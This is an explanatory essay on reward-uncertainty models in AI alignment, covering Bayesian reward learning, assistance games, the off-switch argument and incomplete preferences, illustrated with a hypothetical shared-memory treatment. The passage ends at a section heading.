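# Unknown and Nonexistent Human Preferences in Reward-Uncertainty Models

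## Unknown, missing and equal preferences

Reward-uncertainty models are designs for AI systems that serve a person without knowing beforehand what that person wants. The AI starts with several hypotheses about the person's preferences, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it sees what the person says and does. Bayesian reward learning works this way, as do assistance games, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. These designs appeal to people who work on AI safety because an AI that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask and to let that person stop it. But they assume that the person has a preference to learn, and people may not have one about everything, especially about situations unlike any they have met.

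Suppose a clinic offers Mara and her sister an untried treatment that would make them share all their memories permanently. Her sister has agreed, so the decision is Mara's. The options are to take the treatment (X), take it and receive £1,000 (X+), or stay as she is (O). Mara's AI assistant does not know whether she wants X or O, and there are two possible reasons. Mara may have a settled preference that the assistant has yet to learn, such as wanting nobody in her memories, not even her sister. Or she may have thought about it for weeks and still have no preference. The assistant has only helped her with groceries and train tickets, so it cannot yet tell which is true.

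### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which means that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. "Mara prefers O to X" is therefore a claim about how Mara evaluates the two, not just about which she picks, and it can be true even if the treatment would do her good. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping the mental part, but economists have largely not followed him. Under a strict reading of his definition, if Mara tosses a coin to decide and then signs the consent form, she prefers the treatment, and nobody who makes a choice can ever lack a preference.

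If Mara is indifferent between X and O, she has compared them and judged them exactly equally good, so any small improvement to one would make it the better option.

Preferences are complete when, for any two options, they rank one as better or both as equal. Orthodox decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, as Lederman (2023) notes, though people have long doubted it. The assumption is also standard in AI teaching. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, list completeness among the properties of a rational agent's preferences. They also list transitivity, the rule that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

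A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the numbers need not measure pleasure or any other inner sensation; they only have to match the person's ordering. But u(X) must be larger than, smaller than or equal to u(O), so anyone who describes Mara with a utility function assumes that her preferences are complete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to reward and utility functions because they leave no room for what they call preferential gaps, pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

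A preferential gap is a missing preference, whereas an unknown preference is a definite preference that the person has but the AI has not yet learned.

### The small-improvement test

A Mara who is indifferent and a Mara with no verdict may both shrug when the assistant asks about X and O. Philosophers tell them apart with the small-improvement test. The idea is older than the philosophical debate around it: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version for preferences to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and an argument that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. For Mara it goes like this:

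1. Mara compares X with O and prefers neither.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that she finds them exactly equal.
3. She compares X+ with X. It is the same treatment with £1,000 on top, and she prefers X+.
4. If X+ beats X, and X is exactly as good as O, then X+ has to beat O as well.
5. She compares X+ with O. If she still cannot rank them, the supposition in step 2 was false, and X and O were not equal.

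Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Wang uses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student could do a little more for the fight, and clearly understood this, he would be as stuck as before. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, adds a small benefit to each option in turn. If Mara still has no preference when offered £1,000 for taking the treatment, and none when offered £1,000 for refusing it, her attitude is what Hare calls insensitive to mild sweetening. The sweetening has to be mild because a million pounds might well give her a preference.

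Step 4 depends on transitivity, which one can dispute. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* does so by starting from the premise that Mara's preferences must be complete. Since she prefers neither X nor O, they must then be equal, and so must X+ and O. But she prefers X+ to X, so transitivity must fail. The test is therefore evidence against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to trust transitivity more. Poole and Mackworth give the usual reason, the money pump. If Mara holds X, she would pay to have X+ instead, then willingly swap X+ for O and O for X. She would end up with X again, having lost the payment. This reason is decent but not decisive, because Mara might agree to the same swaps if her preferences had a gap between the options.

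The test also requires an improvement that Mara can notice, such as £1,000 in the bank. The encyclopedia's article on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so each seems as good as the next, yet a person may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Indifference that comes from failing to perceive a difference is therefore not transitive, and a test that relied on an imperceptible improvement would prove nothing.

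For an AI assistant, the test's most important limitation is that it can rule out equality but not ignorance. Suppose Mara does have a verdict but has not worked it out, and staying as she is (O) is worth £5,000 more to her than the treatment (X). She prefers X+ to X but cannot say how either compares with O, although X+ is still worth £4,000 less to her than O. A Mara with no verdict would give exactly the same answers. Wang handles this by stipulating that the student has accurate forecasts of what each choice would bring and that the choice is still hard. Wang grants that a minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, think such hardness is always ignorance of some kind.

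Philosophers also disagree about how options are related if they are not equal. John Broome holds that it is indeterminate which of the usual relations applies, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Both views are mainly about value and apply to preference only by extension. On either view, assigning one number to each option would misdescribe Mara's preferences.

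### Verdicts that Mara cannot state

A person who cannot yet put a preference into words still has that preference. It counts as an unknown preference, even though she knows no more about it than the assistant does.

In *Preference Discovery* (2018), the economists Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig describe how one of them expected to dislike celeriac, which she had never eaten, then tried it and liked it. Their model has an agent, Alice, who is born with stable tastes that she does not know. She has a probability distribution over how much utility each good would give her, and she learns the true figure once she has consumed enough of it. Trying a new good uses up money that she could have spent on something she already likes, so she will never discover some of her tastes. The economists also ran an online experiment with fictitious goods whose values they fixed in advance. Participants saw only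 a noisy guess of each good's value until they tried it. They left some goods untried, and the errors that lasted tended to be pessimistic, because people avoid goods they expect to dislike and so never correct a low guess. The experiment makes it credible that a preference, if there is one, can stay unknown to its owner indefinitely. It cannot show that people have such hidden preferences, because the researchers assigned the values themselves.

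Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls a gap in someone's ranking "tentative" if more information or reflection could still close it, and "assertive" if it remains after the reasoning is done. Sen's example is Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but cannot do both. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone can and still put neither above the other. He can still rank many other outcomes; for example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

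The terms "tentative" and "assertive" don't correspond exactly to "unknown" and "missing". A tentative gap might close because Mara uncovers an answer she already had, or because further thought gives her a new one.

### Novel states

A novel state is a state of the world unlike those in which the person formed her preferences. A state can be novel because she cannot know beforehand what it would be like. The standard example, repeated in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting durian for the first time, since other people's descriptions do little to prepare anyone for it. A state can also be novel because it would change what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a prospective parent who cares little about sleep until the baby arrives. Mara's treatment would probably be novel in both ways. The most similar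 case in that literature is gaining or losing a sense, where past experience seems to help least.

People often value things they cannot picture, so Mara can have a preference about a novel state such as shared memory even if she cannot know what it is like. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can reason from green and red ones and expect it not to be very different. If everyone who looks inside a box has a good experience that none of them can describe, it makes sense to look. Likewise, if every pair of siblings who took the treatment had begged for a reversal within a week, Mara could easily prefer O without knowing how the treatment felt.

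L. A. Paul, the philosopher whose work revived the subject, replies that such choices are not based on what the experience is like, and that relying on other people's valuations is not an authentic way to make such a personal decision. That may be a fair objection to this way of making big decisions, but it does not show that the resulting preference is missing.

People can also lack preferences between familiar options, as in Wang's lighter example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. And options that differ in kind can be easy to rank. As Sen remarks, a person who loves bananas and hates apples does not agonise over the lack of a common unit. So novelty is only a reason for an assistant to suspect that a preference is missing.

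### How the assistant learns and chooses

Let θ, the reward parameter, stand for Mara's true preferences. For simplicity, suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about θ. Either Mara wants the treatment and X has utility 1, or she does not and X has utility −1. Staying as she is has utility 0 under both hypotheses. The assistant's prior probability is 50% for each.

The assistant asks Mara, and she answers that she would take the treatment. How much her answer should count depends on how reliably her answers follow her preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common assumption in the field is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c), where β sets the reliability. When β is zero, Mara answers at random, and when β is large, she almost always names the option she prefers. With β at about 1.39,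 she says she would take the treatment 80% of the time if she wants it and 20% of the time if she does not.

Bayes' rule tells the assistant to multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the answer, and then to rescale so that the results add up to 1:

P(wants X, given her answer) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This new probability distribution over θ is the posterior. A second, independent answer in favour of the treatment would raise the 80% to about 94%.

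The assistant chooses by expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For example, a bet that wins $105 or loses $100 at even odds has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50, so someone who maximises expected value takes it. Before Mara answered, with 50% on each hypothesis, the treatment had an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, level with staying as she is. After her first answer, it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, against 0 for staying as she is, and the assistant favours X. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If an unwanted treatment had utility −10 instead of −1, the treatment's expected utility before she answered would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and the assistant would have favoured O.

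Both hypotheses give Mara a preference. A third hypothesis could assign X a utility of 0, but that would mean she is indifferent. No utility value for X can represent her having no verdict.

### Three views

Whether this is a defect in the model depends on whether a preference can be missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences distinguishes incomplete rankings that can be completed in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all, and the three main views of Mara's case roughly correspond to these categories. On one view, she has a preference between X and O, even if it is hard to uncover, and the task is to find it. On another, she has no preference to find, and an accurate description of her leaves the pair unranked, perhaps by using several utility functions that disagree about it. On the third, Mara forms a preference when somebody asks her, based on whatever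 the question brings to mind, and a different question might have led her to a different preference.

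## The view that the preference exists and must be found

If Mara has a preference between the treatment and staying as she is, her assistant lacks only information. Either she ranks one option above the other or the two tie exactly, and enough evidence would show which is true.

Even someone who doubts the philosophy behind this assumption has good practical reasons to build an assistant on it. People are bad at writing down everything they want, so an assistant that treated every gap in its instructions as a missing preference would often be wrong. Wrongly assuming that a preference doesn't exist also seems much worse than wrongly assuming that it does. If the assistant assumes that Mara has a preference and she has none, it will probably bother her with a few pointless questions. If it assumes that she has none and she does, it may stop asking and sign her up for a permanent treatment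 that she would have refused.

### Learning from imperfect choices

Besides the prior, P(θ), Bayesian reward learning needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible choice if a given hypothesis is true. With Boltzmann rationality, the likelihood of choosing option c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β × U_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β × U_θ(c′))

Here U_θ(c) is the expected utility of c if θ is true, and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior:

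P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) × P(θ′)

At the earlier β of about 1.39, Mara says yes 80% of the time to a treatment with utility 1. She would say yes about 94% of the time if the utility were 2, and about 67% if it were 0.5. Under this formula, mistakes are more common when less depends on the answer, which is a sensible first guess about people. She says yes half the time only when the two utilities are equal. Each of these probabilities is conditional on some θ, and the formula gives no probability for a person without one.

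### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of learning into a game for two players, a human and a robot. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and works backwards to a reward function that would explain the actions. In the cooperative version, now usually called an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is learning and can help it. The game goes like this:

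1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a value of θ, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The human observes θ and the robot does not.
3. Both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
5. The world moves to a new state, and the players repeat steps 3 to 5.

The human and the robot both aim to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Because they share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately. The paper proves that an optimal robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the full history.

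Its main example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. With optimal play, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

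This clever result requires a human who knows her own preferences remarkably well. If her θ is 0.49, she should make one of each, but if it is 0.40, she should make two staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of teaching on a navigation task, giving a simulated human 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters. Demonstrations designed to teach did better on every measure than demonstrations designed only to maximize reward. This is decent evidence that teaching helps when a person has a θ and knows what it is.

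### Why an unsure assistant defers

The best-known safety argument for these models comes from a smaller game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a plan whose utility to the human is U, which may be negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or defer by proposing the plan and letting the human approve it or switch the robot off.

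In the theorem, the human is rational, meaning that she approves the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring is then never worse than the robot's other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The proof takes a few lines. When the robot defers, the human gets U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's probabilities preserves both inequalities, so

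E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Deferring beats acting by the expected losses the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the expected gains she allows. If losses and gains are both possible, deferring is better than either alternative.

This is a result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates on it by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. The human's approval or refusal is free information about whether U is above or below zero.

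*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking therefore has an expected utility of 10, against 0 for doing nothing. If Rob proposes the booking first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case its utility to her averages 30. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from Alice's ability to refuse a booking she would dislike, which has a 40% chance of arising and would be worth −20 to her on average.

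Neth also gives a version in which Rob is more confident, with the utility spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking outright is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5. The incentive to defer shrinks as Rob becomes more confident, but it remains as long as Alice might dislike the hotel.

Mara's assistant is in a similar position. At even odds that she wants the treatment, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0. If Mara knows what she wants, deferring to her is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. That value would be the same if an unwanted treatment had utility −10, because she would refuse it. This reasoning requires that her approval depend on U, and deferring can fail when it doesn't.

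### The robot and the lava

The models can also handle some novel states. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, also named Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function therefore assigns lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that took the function literally might drive into it.

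Inverse reward design treats the function that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she meant. Her written function is a proxy for the true one. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

The training environment has no lava, so two candidate true rewards that differ only about lava give the proxy the same likelihood. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or 10, independently of everything else. It learns something about grass from Alice's proxy but nothing about lava, so those three probabilities stay the same. The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior, plans for the worst of them and drives around the lava.

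The researchers tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava in the simpler versions, but it did worse when Alice's proxy relied on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The robot then had to infer her true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. This was harder because the labels are not a linear function of the raw observations. The researchers admit that the robot would avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold.

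Lava is probably the best example for the view that gaps are only missing information. Alice had never considered lava, but she would answer immediately if the robot could ask her about it. The follow-up papers *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) likewise suppose that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. In the divide-and-conquer method, the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

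But lava is an easy example, because Alice already wants her robot to arrive in one piece and lava would destroy it. Her preference about lava follows from an old preference and a fact. Mara's treatment may be different, because she could know every fact about shared memory and still find that some of her existing preferences favor the treatment and others oppose it. The grid world can't represent such a case, because its programmers wrote a penalty for lava into the true reward before the robot started.

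### Four assumptions about θ

These models suit an unknown preference very well because of what they assume about θ:

1. θ has one true value at a time. The robot may consider thousands of candidates, but only one of them is correct.
2. That value exists before anybody asks about it. In the original assistance game, chance fixes θ at the start and it never changes.
3. The human's behaviour depends on θ. In Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the dependence is as direct as it could be, because at some point the human simply hands over the complete reward function.
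4. The AI's actions reveal θ without creating it. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice prefers, and sets the complication aside because Good's theorem does not allow for it.

If Mara wants nobody in her memories, not even her sister, the mathematics is the right tool because her case meets all four conditions: she has one preference, she had it before the clinic called, it affects what she says, and her assistant did not create it.

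### Why the assistant's ranking has no gaps

An assistant can always rank X and O, however uncertain it is, even though Mara may be unable to. This follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose the assistant has n hypotheses with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Each hypothesis comes with a utility function, U₁ to Uₙ, that assigns a number to every option, so each is a complete ranking. The assistant values an option x at the average:

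Ū(x) = p₁U₁(x) + p₂U₂(x) + … + pₙUₙ(x)

Ū(x) and Ū(y) are averages of numbers, so they are numbers themselves. For any two options x and y, Ū(x) is therefore larger than, smaller than or equal to Ū(y), so the assistant has ranked them. The ranking is transitive because the order of numbers is transitive.

Ū also works as an ordinary utility function for gambles. Suppose x leads to outcome o with probability q(o). The assistant can work out the expected utility of x under each hypothesis and then average over hypotheses, or it can average the utilities of each outcome first and then take the expectation. It gets the same total either way:

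Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ q(o)Uᵢ(o) = Σₒ q(o) Σᵢ pᵢUᵢ(o)

So if an assistant is unsure which of many complete rankings is Mara's, it acts exactly as it would if it were certain that her ranking was their average, which is also complete.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot in their supplies game can learn nothing more, it should act as if θ were its mean. If the human's choice leaves θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3, the robot acts as if θ were 1/6. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* likewise plans with the mean of its posterior.

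The small-improvement test shows that the assistant is strictly indifferent between X and O, rather than having a gap in its ranking. With 50% on each hypothesis, it values both at 0. If the £1,000 is added to X and is worth 0.01 to Mara under both hypotheses, the assistant values X+ at 0.01 and ranks it above O. If the £1,000 is added to O instead, the assistant ranks O with the money above X. Any improvement, however small, would have the same effect. If Mara herself had no verdict between X and O, adding £1,000 to either one would not make her prefer it.

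One objection is that averaging ignores the assistant's ability to learn more, which is the point of these models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in the off-switch paper that a robot can replace its uncertainty with an average only if it will get no further evidence about the reward. That is correct, and it is why deferring was worth 0.5 to Mara's assistant when X and O were both worth 0. But "propose the treatment and wait" is also a plan, and its expected utility of 0.5 can be compared with that of any other plan. An assistance game gives every plan an expected total reward, including plans to ask, wait or experiment, so the ranking of plans is also complete.

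Another approach is to plan for the worst case instead of averaging. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* does this because, according to the paper's appendix, planning with the mean throws away the uncertainty that the method obtained. But each option's worst case is still a single number, so the resulting ranking has no gaps either. The assistant's choice can also depend on where the utility scale's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. If O is fixed at 0, X is worth 1 or −1, so its worst case is −1 and the cautious assistant picks O. If X is instead fixed at 0 under both hypotheses, O is worth −1 if Mara wants the treatment and 1 if she doesn't, so its worst case is −1 and the assistant picks X, even though nothing about Mara has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points. The average features of the training environment worked best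 in their tests, though they expected the right reference point to depend on the situation.

Every hypothesis the assistant has about Mara describes someone with complete preferences. The assistant can therefore be unsure which complete ranking she has, but not whether she has one. A defender might reply that the assistant has to do something, and its ranking is a device for deciding what to do. That seems right about the ranking it gets by averaging over the hypotheses, but each individual hypothesis is supposed to describe Mara herself.

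### Newer models

Early assistance games had around ten or fewer possible values of θ. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a far larger one based on the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the human can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then searches ahead for helpful moves.

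A simulated human working alone completed about 71% of the house in 200 actions on average. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80% and the human needed 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When one player broke a block because the assistant had built the walls too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

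In this game θ is the plan, which specifies what belongs in each of the 1,100 cells, even if only air. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point. Someone designing a real house might have no view about the back wall of the shed, but here every question the assistant could ask has a right answer. The study is strong evidence that assistance games can cope with enormous uncertainty, but it provides no evidence about missing preferences because the game has none.

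*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different part of the model. The human and assistant play many rounds, and θ may differ between rounds. In each round, the human observes the current θ and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture about computation is false.

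The model allows Mara's preferences to change, so she can want the treatment in March and not in April. But every round has its θ, so she can't have no preference in May. The algorithms also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, which assumes that the assistant doesn't influence them. The researchers prove that if θ can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well the players can learn to cooperate.

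Work with other aims has the same starting point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is about AI systems that optimise an imperfect proxy. It models the designer's preferences as a random function that gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1, including outcomes the designer has never imagined.

### What Mara would prefer after reflection

θ is better read as what Mara would prefer after full reflection, with all the relevant facts, as much time as she needed and no errors in her reasoning. Defenders of these models therefore don't have to claim that she has an answer ready today.

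This reading has several strengths. It explains how Mara can have a preference that weeks of thought have not yet uncovered, just as people can have tastes they haven't discovered. It fits the lava case, since Alice would know what she wants after a moment's reflection. It also allows Mara to be wrong about herself. If she says yes because she misread the clinic's figures, a good assistant should care about what she would have said if she had read them correctly.

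This view fits the mathematics of assistance games imperfectly, because the human in the game observes θ and today's Mara can't observe the conclusions of a reflection she hasn't finished. A modeller could let her begin unsure of θ and learn about it alongside the assistant. The off-switch proof would still need her to approve the treatment exactly when it is good for her by her reflective standards, but she can only judge it by the standards she has now. The β in the likelihood can account for the difference if her present views are a noisy version of her reflective ones, but not if they are biased in one direction, for example because the thought of surgery frightens her more than it would on reflection.

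The more serious objection is that reflection may have no single end point. If Mara begins by spending a month with siblings who took the treatment, she might come to think of privacy as a habit she could drop, and everything she reads later might seem to confirm it. If she instead begins with a month alone, rereading her old diaries, she might come to think of privacy as part of who she is, and be alarmed by the siblings' closeness when she finally meets them. She ends up knowing the same facts in either case and makes no mistake, yet in the first she prefers the treatment and in the second she prefers to stay as she is.

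A defender could treat these as two hypotheses about θ and give each a probability. But the probabilities would describe which route Mara will take, and the assistant can influence that by choosing what to show her first. The assistant would be helping to create the preference it is supposed to discover, which breaks the fourth assumption. The defender could instead define θ by one ideal procedure, with a set order for the siblings and the diaries. Then whoever picks the order decides part of what Mara "really" prefers, and it is hard to see why that counts as finding out about her.

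Perhaps people usually reach the same preference regardless of the order in which they weigh the considerations. Alice would surely reject lava whichever came first, but nobody knows whether the order would matter for permanent shared memory.

Reflection might also end without any ranking, as it may for Sen's Ashraf. If the same happened to Mara, the reflective reading would give her no θ for this pair of options. A defender could insist that nobody has fully reflected until they have ranked every pair, but that assumes preferences are complete, which the other side denies.

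## The view that some preferences are missing

Economists have doubted completeness for about as long as they have relied on it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms are the usual foundation of expected utility theory, thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote this remark and call the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences "by now beyond dispute", which overstates the agreement, since some philosophers still deny that preferences have gaps. But if those who doubt completeness are right, Mara could weigh the treatment against staying as she is, without making any mistake, and still have no preference for her assistant to find.

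### Decision theory without completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt expected utility theory without the axiom. Aumann thought that none of the usual axioms described people accurately, but found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person may feel unable to decide honestly. People can also have rough rankings without having exact ones. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the odds are reversed, yet have no exact odds at which the two are equally good.

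Aumann kept a single utility function but gave it a weaker meaning. If Mara prefers X to O, then u(X) is larger than u(O). But u(X) can also be larger when she doesn't rank the two at all, because the function gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. Someone who has only the function therefore can't tell which of its rankings reflect her preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem by using a set of utility functions, U, instead of one. For any two lotteries p and q, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities,

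p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

The left side of this unanimity rule means that the person finds p at least as good as q, and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. The person strictly prefers p if its expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in the set and higher under at least one. If p has the higher expected utility under one function and q has the higher under another, the person has no ranking of the two.

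Their theorem shows when such a set exists. It adds two axioms to a transitive ranking that may have gaps. Independence requires that if Mara finds p at least as good as q, she still does after the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both. Continuity requires that if a ranking holds at every step of a sequence of lotteries, it also holds at the limit. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, or more generally if the outcomes form a compact metric space, a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when some set of utility functions represents it. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a weaker continuity axiom is not always enough if the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions, but this doesn't affect a choice with a handful of outcomes.

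The economist Truman Bewley had already applied a unanimity rule to beliefs in 1986. In Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, the set contains probability distributions instead of utility functions. Mara might know exactly how much she would mind falling out with her sister, but have no precise idea how likely the treatment is to cause it. Better forecasts could close that gap, but not a gap in her tastes, which is what the set of utility functions represents. Bewley also made an assumption about behaviour, called inertia, that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Mara would then stay as she is, but the unanimity rule alone does not imply this.

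### The same functions under two rules

Suppose two utility functions are relevant to Mara's choice. One, u₁, gives more weight to closeness with her sister, and the other, u₂, gives more weight to privacy.

| | X | O | X with 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 8 | 4 | 8.5 |
| u₂ | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |

A Bayesian assistant treats u₁ and u₂ as rival hypotheses. If it assigns each a probability of 50%, it ranks X above O, with expected utilities of 5.5 and 5. Under the unanimity rule, neither option ranks above the other, because u₁ favors X and u₂ favors O.

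Adding 0.5 to X under both functions doubles X's average lead over O. Unanimity still ranks neither option above the other, since O remains ahead under u₂, by 6 to 3.5. Yet the improved treatment is better than the original under both functions. The small-improvement test is designed to detect this pattern, which no average can produce. Unanimity would rank X above O only if X gained at least 3 under both functions, and O above X only if X lost at least 4, so any change in between leaves the two options unranked. With equal weights, the average ties them only if X loses exactly 0.5.

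The assistant's 50% is its confidence that u₁ is Mara's true ranking, and evidence can change it. The assistant favours X whenever this confidence is above 3/7, or about 43%. In a set that represents a gap, each function instead captures part of how Mara sees the choice, so neither has a probability of being her true ranking. She prefers one option only where the functions agree.

Averaging, unlike unanimity, also requires the assistant to know how much a unit of u₁ is worth in units of u₂. Suppose someone doubles every number in u₂, so that X gets 6 and O gets 12. O is still better than X under u₂, so unanimity gives the same result as before. But the averages are now 7 for X and 8 for O, so the assistant switches to O. Dubra and colleagues prove that the functions in a set can be rescaled separately without changing the ranking the set represents. If Mara has never settled how closeness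 trades against privacy, it is hard to see what would make any one conversion between u₁ and u₂ correct.

A 2002 draft of the paper by Dubra and colleagues builds a single utility function in much the same way as the assistant does. It scales the functions in the set and adds them up, and the result respects every preference the person has. But nobody can tell from the result which preferences are missing. If the averages are 5.5 and 5, Mara could slightly prefer the treatment or have no preference.

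Someone with gaps in their preferences can still have definite preferences about related choices. Suppose one coin toss gives Mara X with 0.5 added on heads and O with 0.5 added on tails, while another gives her plain O on heads and plain X on tails. She prefers the first toss because it is worth more under both u₁ (6.5 against 6) and u₂ (5 against 4.5). Hare endorses this preference, and it seems sensible, because she gets an improved outcome whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the oddity that, however the coin lands, Mara has no preference between what she gets and what the other toss would have given her.

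Analysts also use the unanimity rule when they lack information, so the rule alone does not show that a person's preference is missing. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, separate methods that treat gaps as part of a person's preferences from methods that leave a pair unranked because the person has not said enough. Methods of the second kind collect every ranking that fits the person's statements and draw only the conclusions that hold in all of them. If Mara has told her assistant only about groceries, such a method leaves X and O unranked even if she has a firm preference between them. The rule shows that Mara lacks a preference only if the set of rankings describes her preferences themselves, and not just the limits of what her assistant knows about them.

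### Values without a common measure

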